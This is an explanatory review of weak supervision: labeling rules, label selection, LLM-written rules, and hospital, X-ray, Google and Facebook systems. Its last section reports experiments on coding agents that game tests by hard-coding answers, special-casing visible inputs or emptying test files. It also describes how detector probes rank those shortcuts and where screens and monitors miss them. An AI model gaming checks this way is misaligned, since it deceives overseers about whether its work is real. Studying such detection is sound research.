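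These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. A thousand labels over 77 intents is 13 per intent, close to Zhu and colleagues' ten per class. Even when the crossover comes late, the advantage can be very small, as the results for three tasks show. The scores are accuracies, except those for the terms of service, which are F-measures averaged over the classes.

| Task | Hand labels | Rule labels, then hand labels | Hand labels only |
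|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 100 | 62.5 | 50.4 |
| | 401 | 72.6 | 68.4 |
| | 803 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Voice-assistant requests | 127 | 81.1 | 75.3 |
| | 508 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| | 1,016 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Terms of service | 50 | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| | 200 | 58.2 | 34.7 |

The rules were worth 12 points on chemical–protein relations with 100 hand labels, but half a point with 803. Their advantage was largest and lasted longest on the terms of service, the task most like a search for rare misbehaviour. (The paper's text puts the remaining gap there at only 5%, which doesn't fit its own table.)

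Better rules also raised the crossover. For chemical–protein relations, the team changed some keywords, made seven rules account for the distance between the two substances in the text, and consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience. Precision rose from 55% to 63%, coverage fell from 86% to 81%, and the crossover measured by F-measure rose from 800 hand labels to about 1,600. The team also reused its English rules on Chinese and Japanese requests machine-translated into English, and the crossover was above 1,000 hand labels in both languages.

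A crossover point leaves out some of the work and skill that rules require. The people who wrote the rules looked at hand-labelled examples while writing them, 250 for the product reviews. Zhu and colleagues add that a good rule-writer needs to know the subject and be able to program, and that labelling some cases by hand may be faster and cheaper.

### Training on fewer weak labels

The new chemical–protein rules gave up some coverage for precision. One can make the same trade after the rules have run, by discarding the labels that look least reliable. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, tested this two years before the same three researchers published the bounds on coverage expansion. Their method needs no gold labels to rank the weak ones:

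1. A pretrained model such as BERT turns every covered case into an embedding.
2. A program links each case to its 20 nearest neighbours among the covered cases. A link has the weight 1 / (1 + distance), so close neighbours count for more.
3. For each case, the program adds up the weights of the links to cases with a different weak label. It subtracts the sum expected if the same labels had been dealt out at random, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the cut statistic.
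4. The detector trains only on the cases with the lowest scores.

Suppose half of the weak labels are positive and a case has 20 equally close neighbours. On average, 10 would disagree with its label by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.24. If only two disagree, the score is (2 − 10) / 2.24 = −3.6, and the case is probably kept. If 12 disagree, the score is 0.9, and the case is probably removed.

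Lang and colleagues tested this on seven WRENCH datasets with five ways of combining votes and two language models. Accuracy improved in 61 of the 70 combinations. The average gain across all 70 was 3.65 points, and the largest was 19 points. They used a gold validation set to choose what share of the labels to keep, but 100 validation cases were enough to preserve most of the gains. Keeping 60% of the labels in every case, with no validation set, gave a median gain of 1.7 points. Dropping suspicious labels worked better than changing them to match their neighbours, which mostly failed.

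They also derived a bound that shows when discarding labels should pay. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the positive weak labels, b the share among the negative ones, and m the number of weak labels in the smaller class. The detector's excess error is then at most roughly proportional to

1 / ((1 − a − b) × √m).

If a and b are both 25%, discarding half the labels improves the bound only if the error among the rest falls below about 15%. Discarding labels can help much less when the rules are precise. With a = 5% and b = 1%, even removing every wrong label would improve the bound only if less than 12% of the labels were discarded. The bound assumes that the views of the rules and the detector are conditionally independent, as in co-training, so it doesn't account for any harm from keeping an unrepresentative subset.

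Lang and colleagues themselves warn of that harm. Selection may keep only easy cases, and the data are already skewed before it starts because keyword rules label only texts that contain the keywords. The method also misses errors that occur together. For example, the second rule labelled the 40 transcripts with hard-coded answers as honest. If these transcripts resemble one another, the 20 nearest neighbours of each may all be among the other 39 and have the same wrong label. The labels would then look reliable because they match, and the detector would train on them.

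### Rules and labels from language models

Language models can now write the rules or label the cases directly. In 2023, Huang and colleagues used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to write rules for WRENCH tasks. For text-message spam, eight of its rules covered every message, and the final detector's F-measure was 4 points higher than with the hand-written rules. But Codex's rules were less accurate on average, at 90% compared with 97% for the hand-written ones.

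A rule can reach full coverage by naively labelling every unmatched case as negative. One Codex rule for YouTube comments returns "spam" if the comment contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and "not spam" otherwise, although the prompt allowed it to abstain.

Rules from later models have similar faults. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated rule that marks a text message as legitimate if it contains "call" or "message", although both words are common in spam. The paper's program uses a few dozen hand-labelled cases to repair such rules by adding conditions. For example, one rule labelled any product review containing "star" as positive, and the program changed it to label reviews that also contain "one" as negative. Repairs improved the labels on eight of nine datasets.

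The same hand labels might do as much good if the classifier were trained on them directly. Lam and colleagues gave their system EXPONA a small hand-labelled set for each of eleven tasks, and also trained the same kind of small neural network on that set alone. EXPONA beat that network by 16 points on YouTube spam, with 18 hand labels, and by 11 points on financial comments, with 87. On the other nine tasks the difference was between 0 and about 4 points. Of two earlier systems in which language models write the rules, one did worse than the hand labels alone on seven of the eleven tasks, and the other on ten.

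Direct labelling is often more accurate than either. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label seven datasets from a description of the task, and it was more accurate than their repaired rules on six. The exception was chemical–protein relations, where GPT-4o was right 27.4% of the time and the rules' combined vote was right 37.9% of the time. They considered the $254.42 bill prohibitive, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and we can't infer much about current models from its price or its weakness in biochemistry.

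Rules may still be worthwhile for very large collections. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a frontier model writes programs for each search topic, which judge how relevant each document is. On three years of a standard search benchmark, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it judged the documents directly. Writing the programs costs less than $0.50 per topic, however many documents there are. The paper leaves testing their robustness to documents stuffed with keywords to future work.

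Some projects still prefer a small set of expert labels. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) links public records of software flaws to a catalogue of attack methods. The project compared expert labels with labels derived automatically by chaining several databases, then trained only on the expert labels and kept the derived ones as a separate weak signal.

### What an average leaves out

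All these comparisons rely mainly on averages. In the transcript example, a detector that misses all 250 transcripts with hard-coded answers loses at most 2.5 points of accuracy, less than the average gain from discarding doubtful labels. A change in training could therefore raise the benchmark score even if the detector no longer found any hard-coded answers.

Scores for each class reveal some of this. On chemical–protein relations, Lam and colleagues found that one of the earlier systems had an F-measure of zero for three rare relations, because its rules did not effectively cover them. The overall score weights each class by its size, so these failures hardly affect it. But rules can also miss a type of case within a large class, and class scores don't show this. One Yelp review in the same study complains that a business has closed to the public while its storefront still advertises opening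 hours. The review contains no words like "terrible" or "rude staff", and no rule from either of the earlier systems matched it. Only a test restricted to cases that no rule matched would show how well a detector handles such complaints.

Classifiers trained on hand labels and on rule labels can get the same average score but miss different kinds of cheating. A random sample for hand-labelling would normally include some hard-coded answers, which the test-file rule never labels as cheating.

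## Systems in medicine and industry

In most of the text benchmarks, the rules and the detector use the same text. In working systems, the rules often use information that the detector isn't given, such as a diagnosis code that arrives after the patient has gone home, or an internal database that is too slow to query for every user. Co-training theory suggests that this separation should help, because the detector can't copy a rule without the rule's inputs. Four systems from hospitals and large companies provide some evidence on whether it does, although none was built to test this.

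### Medical records with the rule's evidence removed

Halpern, Horng and colleagues (2016) wanted to recognise emergency patients' conditions early enough to give their doctors useful reminders. In *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework*, they use rules called "anchors", which are signs that almost guarantee a condition. For example, the phrase "from nursing home" is an anchor for living in a nursing home, and a diabetes drug in the medication history is an anchor for diabetes. An emergency physician chose anchors for 42 conditions, spending about ten minutes on each.

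Anchors should also have a constant catch rate among patients with the condition, because the training follows Elkan and Noto:

1. A program removes the anchors from every record. Around an anchor in free text, it also removes three words on either side, because neighbouring words tend to occur together.
2. A logistic regression learns from what remains of 200,000 records to predict whether an anchor had been there. Its 21,103 features include age, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, and words from the notes of nurses and doctors.
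3. In use, a patient with an anchor gets a score of 1. Every other patient gets the classifier's score, rescaled.

Some anchors are diagnosis codes, which the detector doesn't use at all.

The gold labels came from the treating physicians, who answered questions such as "Do you think this patient has pneumonia?" when they decided where the patient would go next. Halpern and colleagues collected answers for eight of the 42 conditions.

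| Condition | Patients with gold labels | Share positive | AUC on arrival | AUC at the end of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 62,589 | 21.3% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Nursing home resident | 36,256 | 4.5% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Suspected heart problem | 17,258 | 6.8% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weakened immune system | 12,857 | 4.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | 9,934 | 7.3% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Septic shock | 6,867 | 2.0% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
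| Active cancer | 4,091 | 4.2% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Taking blood thinners | 1,082 | 4.7% | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Six of these conditions had enough gold labels to train a second classifier on 5,000 labelled patients. The anchor-based detector did better on all of them except nursing home residence. Its lead was larger early in the visit, when the record contains fewer obvious clues.

The detectors learned to use signals other than their anchors. The anchors for hospital employees exposed to a patient's blood were "employee exposure", "needlestick" and a code for needle accidents, but the detector also gave weight to "stuck", "glove", "thumb" and "washed", none of which means much alone. The detector for allergic reactions gave weight to notes that a patient had no hives, since doctors tend to record a missing symptom only when they suspect a related condition.

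The detectors' performance on patients without an anchor is less clear. The main article gives no score for the anchors alone, and its AUCs include patients who scored 1 because they had an anchor. If 60% of the patients with weakened immune systems had an anchor and no other patients did, an overall AUC of 0.90 would mean an AUC of only 0.75 for the remaining 40%.

The constant-catch-rate condition is also doubtful for some anchors. In the learned model for diabetes, the strongest sign was the abbreviation "DM" in the doctor's comments, and the second strongest was a supply of blood glucose tests in the medication history. Patients who take diabetes drugs are the most likely to have such supplies. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes would have neither the drugs nor the supplies, so the detector would have to rely on signs like a high glucose reading, which also had a large weight.

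Halpern and colleagues report that the emergency department was using all 42 detectors on every patient, including the 34 they had not tested against gold labels. Labelling medical records is still a problem. *RELEAP*, a more recent project on detecting conditions in these records, describes manual chart review as slow and costly and tries to choose the records most worth reviewing.

### X-ray images labelled from written reports

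*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), from Stanford, applies its rules only to the radiologist's report on each chest X-ray and gives its detector, a neural network, only the image. The dataset has 224,316 images from 65,240 patients.

The rules search the summary of each report for phrases that refer to any of 14 findings. Further rules use the grammar of the sentence to identify mentions that deny the finding or express uncertainty about it, and any other mention counts as positive. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) expresses uncertainty, but a rule for "exclude" would count it as a denial, so a rule for "cannot exclude" runs first.

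These rules are broader than the narrow ones in most of this discussion, but they raise the same problem of how to treat cases the rules don't match. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) counted the labels in 190,460 of the reports. An enlarged heart was ruled out in 7,809 reports and not mentioned in 152,667. The network's training data treats both groups as negative, so about 95% of its negative labels for this finding come from the naive method.

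Irvin and colleagues tested the network on 500 cases. The reference standard was the majority vote of five radiologists who looked at the images. The network's AUC was 0.97 for fluid around the lungs, 0.85 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), and at least 0.9 for the other three findings tested. On three of the five findings, the network did better than each of three other radiologists, but not better than their majority vote.

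They then compared the network with the rule labels for the same 500 cases. They scored the labels twice, first counting every "uncertain" label as wrong and then counting every one as right. Even with the second, generous score, the labels did no better than the network on four of the five findings, all except atelectasis. This is good evidence of label correction in a system whose detector could not copy its rules.

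However, part of the improvement comes from how Irvin and colleagues defined the correct labels. For *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) had a radiologist examine why labels from the reports disagreed with labels from the images. In 49 of the 500 cases, the report indicated fluid in the lungs but the five radiologists saw none. Often the report's author had compared the image with an earlier one and written something like "nearly resolved". Neither the five radiologists nor the network had the earlier images, so the network may be credited with correcting a label when it only lacked the same information as the radiologists.

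### Findings that the reports leave out

Disagreements in the other direction are blind spots. Of 151 images that showed an enlarged heart, 101 had reports that a radiologist, reading the text alone, labelled negative. Jain and colleagues explain that patients in intensive care have many X-rays in a row, and that their reports often leave out an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Better rules can't recover a finding that is missing from the report.

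In another 2021 paper, *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues), the same group trained image networks on labels from the CheXpert rules and tested them on these 500 cases. The table combines results from both papers. An enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the middle of the chest, which includes the heart, and a lung opacity is any area of the lung that looks denser than it should.

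| Finding | Images that show it | Labelled negative from the report | Network's AUC, "uncertain" trained as negative | Network's AUC, "uncertain" trained as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 223 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The reports identify at most a third of enlarged hearts, yet the network still ranks the images for this finding fairly well. This would be expected if the reports' omissions have little to do with what the image shows. The network could still tend to miss enlarged hearts in intensive-care patients. Their images often show tubes and lines, and a network could learn that an enlarged heart next to a breathing tube rarely has a positive label. Neither paper gives a separate score for these patients.

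The AUC of 0.30 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum means that the detector, which had no access to the rules' evidence, tended to rank positive cases below negative ones. Jain and colleagues don't explain this, but the catch rate may. A radiologist who reports an enlarged heart has little reason to add that the middle of the chest is wide, so some of the most obvious positives may have had no label. More than half of the positive labels in that version also came from uncertain mentions. Irvin and colleagues note that phrases such as "stable cardiac contours" count as uncertain, although they can describe a heart of any size.

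Treating "uncertain" as positive worked better for atelectasis, raising the AUC on Irvin and colleagues' validation set from 0.811 to 0.858. Reports often mention "atelectasis versus consolidation" (consolidation is fluid or other material filling part of the lung). The rules label both as uncertain, but the radiologists who read the images often chose atelectasis alone. The best way to treat an uncertain label therefore depended on how radiologists write about each finding, which nobody could have worked out from the labels.

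Reading the reports more accurately didn't help the image networks much. Networks trained on labels from CheXbert, a more accurate labeler described below, had the same weighted average AUC as those trained on the rules' labels, 0.83, when "uncertain" counted as negative. With labels from VisualCheXbert, the average rose to 0.87, and the AUC for an enlarged cardiomediastinum rose to 0.85. VisualCheXbert is a language model that predicts from the report what radiologists would see in the image. It learns from an image model's output, so it can label a finding positive even if the report doesn't mention it.

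Researchers still use the original rule labels. For example, *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) trains image networks on them.

### A detector that reads the same report

CheXbert uses the same rules but a different detector, a BERT model that Smit and colleagues trained to label the written reports. The detector therefore had access to every word the rules use. It also learned "not mentioned" as a separate label, including for reports whose wording the rules had failed to recognise.

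They tested it on 687 reports from another hospital's collection, labelled by radiologists. The scores are F-measures averaged over the 14 findings. "Biomedical BERT" is the model after further pretraining on medical text. The added paraphrases were made by translating the radiologist-labelled reports into German and back.

| Labeller | Training labels | Average F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | none | 0.743 |
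| BERT | radiologists' labels only | 0.705 |
| BERT | rule labels only | 0.755 |
| BERT | rule labels, then radiologists' labels | 0.775 |
| Biomedical BERT | radiologists' labels with paraphrases | 0.770 |
| Biomedical BERT (the final CheXbert) | rule labels, then radiologists' labels with paraphrases | 0.798 |
| A radiologist, judged against another | none | 0.805 |

BERT trained only on the rules' labels mostly learned the rules. On reports it had not seen in training, its F-measure against those labels was 0.977. It got only eight more of the 9,618 labels in the 687 test reports right than the rules did. It got more denials and expressions of doubt right, but 22 fewer positives. The rules scored 0.743 and the model 0.755, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

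Where the classifier improved on the rules, the wording was usually close to something the rules cover. It recognised "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of "cardiomegaly", the medical term for an enlarged heart. It also labelled the fracture negative in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", which the rules had labelled positive.

The detector also learned specific errors from the rules. The rules match "the heart" or "heart size" but not "heart" alone, so both they and the detector missed "Heart is mildly enlarged". The rules' list of medical devices did not include a jugular introducer, a tube placed in a vein in the neck, and the detector didn't recognise it as a device. Both the rules and the detector also marked pneumonia as present when a report called it "completely resolved".

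The final CheXbert got all of these right, and overall it labeled 131 more items correctly than the rules did. It had trained on radiologists' labels from a set of only 1,000 reports, 250 of which were set aside for choosing settings. Smit and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the improvement, so the examples don't show how often CheXbert fixed a blind spot. The radiologists' labels also account for only part of the final score. Adding them to ordinary BERT without paraphrases raised the F-measure from 0.755 to 0.775, and the paraphrases and medical pretraining account for the rest.

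The rule labels still helped, adding 0.07 to the score of ordinary BERT trained on radiologists' labels alone and 0.028 to that of biomedical BERT trained with paraphrases. This fits the pattern in the benchmarks, where rule labels add less when the alternative is stronger. Even a neural model that only copied the rules would have saved time, because the rules took 36 hours to label the full set of reports on one processor core, and the neural model took 3.7.

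### Internal signals at Google

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of Snorkel that Google engineers used for three classification tasks. Companies have many sources of information that are too slow, too expensive or too private to use in a live product. Rules can still use these sources to label training data offline, and the classifier then learns to predict those labels from signals that are available in production.

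One task was to find content about a particular topic, and another was to find references to a category of products. In each task, fewer than 1.5% of the test items were positive. The topic rules used web addresses, a model that finds the names of people and other entities, and a general topic model. The topic model was too coarse to identify the topic, but it could rule out clearly unrelated content. The product rules used keywords and their translations into ten languages, taken from Google's Knowledge Graph. In both tasks, some rules used signals that the detector could also have used, so the rules' inputs were only partly separate from the detector's.

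The detectors were logistic regressions, and the team compared them with the rules' combined vote on labelled test sets of 11,000 and 13,000 items. Each score is a percentage of the score of a classifier trained on a hand-labelled development set of a similar size.

| Task | Labeller | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Combined rules | 84.4% | 101.7% | 93.9% |
| | Detector | 100.6% | 132.1% | 117.5% |
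| Products | Combined rules | 103.8% | 102.0% | 102.7% |
| | Detector | 99.2% | 110.1% | 105.2% |

On the topic task, the detector found 30% more of the positives than the rules did and was also more precise. On the product task it found 8% more and was slightly less precise. Bach and colleagues estimate that matching the detectors would have taken about 80,000 hand labels for the topic and 12,000 for the products. (The second figure is hard to reconcile with the table, in which a classifier trained on 14,000 hand labels does worse than the detector.)

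The paper's best-known figure, an average improvement of 52% from the internal signals, comes from a comparison with detectors retrained without the rules that used those signals. This tests whether those rules contain useful information, not whether hiding a rule's evidence from the detector helps. Without the rules, precision fell by about half or more on both tasks, while recall rose. The removed rules had probably rejected much of the irrelevant content, as the coarse topic model did.

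The third task was to spot certain events as they happen. The 140 sources of labels used slow signals such as monthly statistics, while the neural network used only what was known about each event at the time, so the two shared no inputs. Bach and colleagues report that the network found 58% more events when Snorkel combined the sources' votes into training labels than when any single positive vote counted as a positive label. They don't compare the network with the sources themselves.

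### Abusive accounts on Facebook

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system for finding fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts that the company's other defences miss. Facebook deliberately separated the evidence used for labelling from the evidence used by the classifier. Rules based on an account's own behaviour, such as sending friend requests too quickly or posting links to known phishing sites, supplied over half of the approximate labels for abusive accounts. User reports and the signatures of known attacks supplied the rest. Facebook's reviewers checked a random sample of the approximate labels and found that 90 to 95% were correct.

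The detector uses more than 20,000 features computed from whatever an account is linked to, such as the average age of its friends' accounts or the number of other accounts that share its device. It uses none of the account's own features. One reason is that an attacker can easily change what an account does but has little control over its friends' friends. The other is the copying problem. Xu and colleagues found that an experimental spam detector relied so heavily on whether a user had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who had.

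Training has two stages:

1. A neural network learns to predict the approximate labels for the four kinds of abuse. It trains on about 32 million accounts labelled abusive and 260 million labelled benign. The benign ones are a random sample of accounts that no approximate source had flagged, so this is the naive method again.
2. The network's last hidden layer turns the features of each account into 32 numbers. A small set of decision trees learns from these numbers and 240,000 labels from human reviewers, half of them abusive.

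The reviewers chose accounts at random for the second stage, so their labels can include kinds of abuse that no rule catches.

Xu and colleagues tested three models on 60,000 reviewed accounts that had passed several of Facebook's earlier checks. Half of the accounts were abusive. The recall figures are for a threshold at which 95% of the flagged accounts were abusive.

| Model | Features | Training labels | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
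|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | the account's own | human | 0.81 | never reached 95% precision |
| One stage | linked accounts and objects | approximate | 0.89 | 22% |
| Two stages | linked accounts and objects | approximate, then human | 0.90 | 50% |

The detector trained on approximate labels alone found about a fifth of the abusive accounts that earlier checks had missed. Adding human labels more than doubled this share but hardly changed the AUC, so the AUC alone would not have shown most of the benefit. The two-stage model that used the human labels also has a different structure, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. Among the four systems, this evaluation comes closest to a test on cases that the labeling rules did not match, though the earlier checks were not exactly the same as those rules.

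Recall at 95% precision was 98% on a random sample of 16,000 accounts from all of Facebook, including those that other systems had caught. The gap between 98% and 50% shows how much a test can overstate a detector's performance if it includes cases that other methods already catch.

The 50% recall probably overstates what the system achieved in use. Half of the test accounts were abusive. If only 5.2% were abusive, the same threshold would flag many more ordinary accounts and precision would be about 51%, unless the published figures already correct for this. In production, precision stayed above 97% for a month, so Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold and accepted lower recall.

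The effect on the site is consistent with this interpretation. Xu and colleagues estimate that, over a similar period, 5.2% of accounts would have been abusive without the system, compared with the 3.8% they observed. By that estimate, the system removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that the other defences had missed. VentureBeat (2019) had earlier reported a 20% reduction over the first two years. Either figure amounts to hundreds of millions of accounts.

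### What the company papers leave out

Google's relative scores don't show how good the detectors were. A recall of 132% could mean an increase from 30% to 40% or from 70% to 92%. The paper also doesn't name the topic or the products. For the topic task, a keyword filter selected the unlabelled items before any rule ran. If the test items went through the same filter, the reported recall doesn't account for anything the filter removed.

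Facebook gives absolute numbers but doesn't divide its test results by kind of abuse, so we can't tell whether the missed half consisted mostly of, for example, hijacked accounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system has little information about accounts with few connections. They also saw no sign of attackers adapting to it, but the published measurements of precision and recall over time cover only one month.

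Outsiders can't check either company's results because the data are private, as are the hospital records that Halpern and colleagues used. CheXpert is public, which is a large part of why researchers know so much about its label errors.

### Whether hiding the evidence helps

The table compares each detector with its own rules.

| System | Rule's evidence | Detector's evidence | Who set the gold labels | Detector compared with its rules |
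|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert, rule labels only | written report | same report | radiologists reading reports | F-measure 0.755 against 0.743 |
| CheXpert network | written report | image | radiologists viewing images | at least as good on four of five findings |
| Google, topic | partly hidden internal signals | signals available in production | Google | F-measure 25% higher |
| Google, products | partly hidden internal signals | signals available in production | Google | F-measure 2% higher |
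| Anchor and learn | codes, drugs and phrases | rest of the record | treating physicians | not reported |
| Facebook, first stage | mostly the account's own behaviour | linked accounts and objects | Facebook's reviewers | not reported |

The pattern is consistent with co-training theory, since the only detector that could see all the evidence its rules used barely improved on them. But this is a single case, and the gain differed considerably between the two Google tasks, which had similar setups.

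The best comparison is between the two X-ray detectors, which learned from the same rules and largely the same reports, but one had more room to improve than the other. The rules already labeled reports nearly as accurately as a radiologist, so a detector judged on reading reports could gain little. Judged against the images, the same labels were poor, with an average F-measure of about 0.5, and a radiologist reading the reports scored no higher than 0.56. The image network could therefore improve greatly on its labels without any special benefit from separate evidence.

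Facebook's results have a similar problem. The one-stage detector, which did not use the accounts' own behaviour, clearly outperformed the behavioural model, which relied almost entirely on it. But the one-stage detector also had about 200 times as many features and over a thousand times as many training labels.

A fair test would change only the detector's input. For the X-rays, one network could be trained on the images alone and another on the images and reports, using the same rule labels, and both could be compared with the judgments of radiologists who viewed the images. I expect the second network would fit the rule labels much better but agree somewhat less with the radiologists. None of these papers ran this test. The closest experiment is Dong and colleagues' deletion of seed words, which usually helped.

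Hiding a rule's evidence from a classifier may prevent it from copying the rule, but doesn't supply labels for the positives that the rule misses. The image network tended to score images with an enlarged cardiomediastinum below those without one, even though it was never given the reports. CheXbert, which was given the full reports, learned to identify several kinds of cases that its rules missed after training on radiologists' labels.

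Hiding the rule's evidence from the detector can discard useful information, but this loss is avoidable because the evidence only has to be hidden during training. Once training is done, Halpern and colleagues give every patient with an anchor the top score. Facebook keeps its rules running alongside the detector, and Xu and colleagues note that manual rules are quite effective at catching accounts with extreme behaviour, which the detector may overlook.

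## Experiments on AI agents

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on coding agents, used a screening rule to choose which cases to examine closely and labelled the rest negative. After training detectors on these labels, the team found shortcuts among the cases the screen had skipped and measured how the detectors ranked those shortcuts. The hospital and company papers don't report how well their detectors rank the positives that their own rules had labelled negative.

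### A screen that supplied the negatives

The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, which had up to three turns to solve each programming-contest problem. In each turn it wrote complete files, and a program ran them against a few visible tests and returned the result. In one version of the task the agent could rewrite the test file as well as its solution, and in the other the tests were read-only. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether the solution worked.

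Jiang and colleagues needed many examples of cheating, so their prompts invited it. With editable tests, the agent was to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". With read-only tests, the prompt said that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs counted as success. Under a neutral read-only prompt, the agent took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so the data say little about how often agents cheat in ordinary use. (With editable tests the invitation hardly mattered. Without it, the agent still took a shortcut in 19.5% of attempts.)

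The collection has 173,561 attempts. Another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled most of them using the problem, the files and the test results, and counted shortcuts whether or not they worked. Most of the shortcuts were hard-coded answers or test tampering, which here includes emptying the test file. Nearly all the rest were special-casing, where the program checks for the visible inputs and runs ordinary code on all others. The model's judgements are not gold labels, but a human annotator, using a language model to help read the code, checked 305 of the final labels and agreed with 97%.

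At first, the team sent the judge only attempts whose solution was at least 20 characters long and that had either passed the visible tests or changed the test file. Every other attempt got a negative label without being judged. This is a slight variation on the naive method, because although the filter didn't assign positive labels itself, any shortcut it missed was labeled negative.

The judge then read a random sample of 1,000 skipped attempts with editable tests and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution. The screen was meant to include attempts that changed the tests, but the length filter had removed these. The judge then read all 4,292 attempts of this type and called 95.5% of them shortcuts. With read-only tests, the screen had skipped every attempt that failed the visible tests, and about 7% of those were unsuccessful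 tries at hard-coding or special-casing.

| | Shortcuts found with the screen | Shortcuts after fuller judging | Share the screen had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 9,370 | 13,481 | 30% |
| Read-only tests | 16,490 | 20,792 | 21% |
| Total | 25,860 | 34,273 | 25% |

The fuller judging added 8,413 positives. Before that, only 5.7% of the negative labels were wrong, yet those labels covered a quarter of the known shortcuts. (Another 36,661 attempts, which failed the tests and left the test file alone, still have unchecked negative labels. Going by the sample, perhaps 200 of them are shortcuts.)

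### Two kinds of missed shortcut, two outcomes

Most of the detectors were probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal states (the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text). Jiang and colleagues compared attempts only with others at the same problem and averaged the AUC over problems, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising problems where cheating is common.

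The wrong labels barely reduced the ability of two of the probes to detect failed attempts at hard-coding and special-casing. These probes ranked such attempts above honest failures with AUCs of 0.993 and 0.991, even though every failed attempt in their read-only training data had been labelled negative.

The result was the opposite for emptied test files. Two other detectors ranked these attempts below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20. MultiMax, one of the two successful probes, reached 0.80. The paper gives no figure for the other successful probe.

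The difference probably arises from how easily a detector can recognise what the screen skipped. A hard-coded program that fails looks much like one that passes, and the label depended on a test run that came after the text the probes read. About 79% of the shortcuts in the read-only training data were labelled positive. A probe that can't distinguish the shortcuts that will fail is therefore close to the harmless case where the catch rate is constant.

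By contrast, an attempt with an emptied test file and no solution is easy to recognise, and almost every one was labelled negative. This matches the case of two kinds of cheating in the theory of unmatched cases, where the detector learns to give low scores to the kind the rule misses. A detector that could partly tell passing from failing attempts also did a little worse on the read-only tests, with an AUC of 0.995 against the flawed labels and 0.977 against the corrected ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that it had partly learned whether an attempt passed.

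An ordinary evaluation, with test labels from the same screen as the training labels, would not have shown the reversal. Scored that way, the two worst detectors had AUCs of 0.976 and 0.989 on editable tests. The shortcuts that the screen missed, 35% of all shortcuts in that test set, were labeled honest.

The detectors had missed these shortcuts because of errors in the original labels, not because the shortcuts were hard to detect. After the team retrained the detectors on the corrected labels, every detector in the main comparison ranked the newly added positives at 0.99 or better.

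### How the probes pool evidence

The agent's last turn can contain 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has an internal state for each of them, and a probe has to turn all of these into one score. The detectors did this in different ways:

- The fixed readouts average the states over many tokens, or take only the last one, and apply a logistic regression. The team added up the scores of dozens of such readouts from different layers of the model.
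- The self-report probe shows the finished files to the model again, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and reads the state at the end of that answer.
- MultiMax gives every token a score and averages the eight highest.
- The attention probe also scores every token, but learns how much weight each should have.

The first two detectors ranked emptied test files below honest failures. The last two handled failed hard-coding well.

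The pooling method determines how an attempt's length affects its score. Suppose the ten tokens where the agent empties the test file score 3 and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0 in an attempt of 40 tokens and −0.9 in one of 400. The MultiMax score is 3 in both, and more tokens can never lower it, because the eight highest scores can only stay the same or rise.

MultiMax may have done better on the emptied files because it depends on the few most suspicious tokens, which probably resemble those in other, correctly labelled cases of test tampering. An average reflects the whole attempt, including the absence of a solution, and in the flawed training data, attempts that emptied a file and had no solution almost always had a negative label. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the state at each token also reflects the text before it,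 so MultiMax could learn something about the whole attempt too.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a related problem. In its early experiments, probes that used the average token or the last token were highly sensitive to response length. Adding a step that learned which tokens to focus on made the score robust to length, and the score still picked up localised signs of cheating. The study didn't vary the labels, so it supports only part of the explanation.

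### Test results as a labelling rule

The HackTrace screen relied heavily on whether an attempt passed its tests. A more common rule uses hidden tests, which the agent can't see. If a program passes every visible test but fails a hidden one, the agent may have written it only to pass the visible tests.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) checked how reliable this rule is. They gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and held back up to 30% of the tests. People then reviewed the solutions flagged by this rule, by a check for changes to the test files, or by a language model.

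The hidden-test rule flagged 14 solutions. Seven were reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task. Three were heuristic solutions that worked for many inputs but not in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, such as tests that reject some correct answers. On the remaining 145 problems, the rule flagged nine solutions, of which only two were reward hacking.

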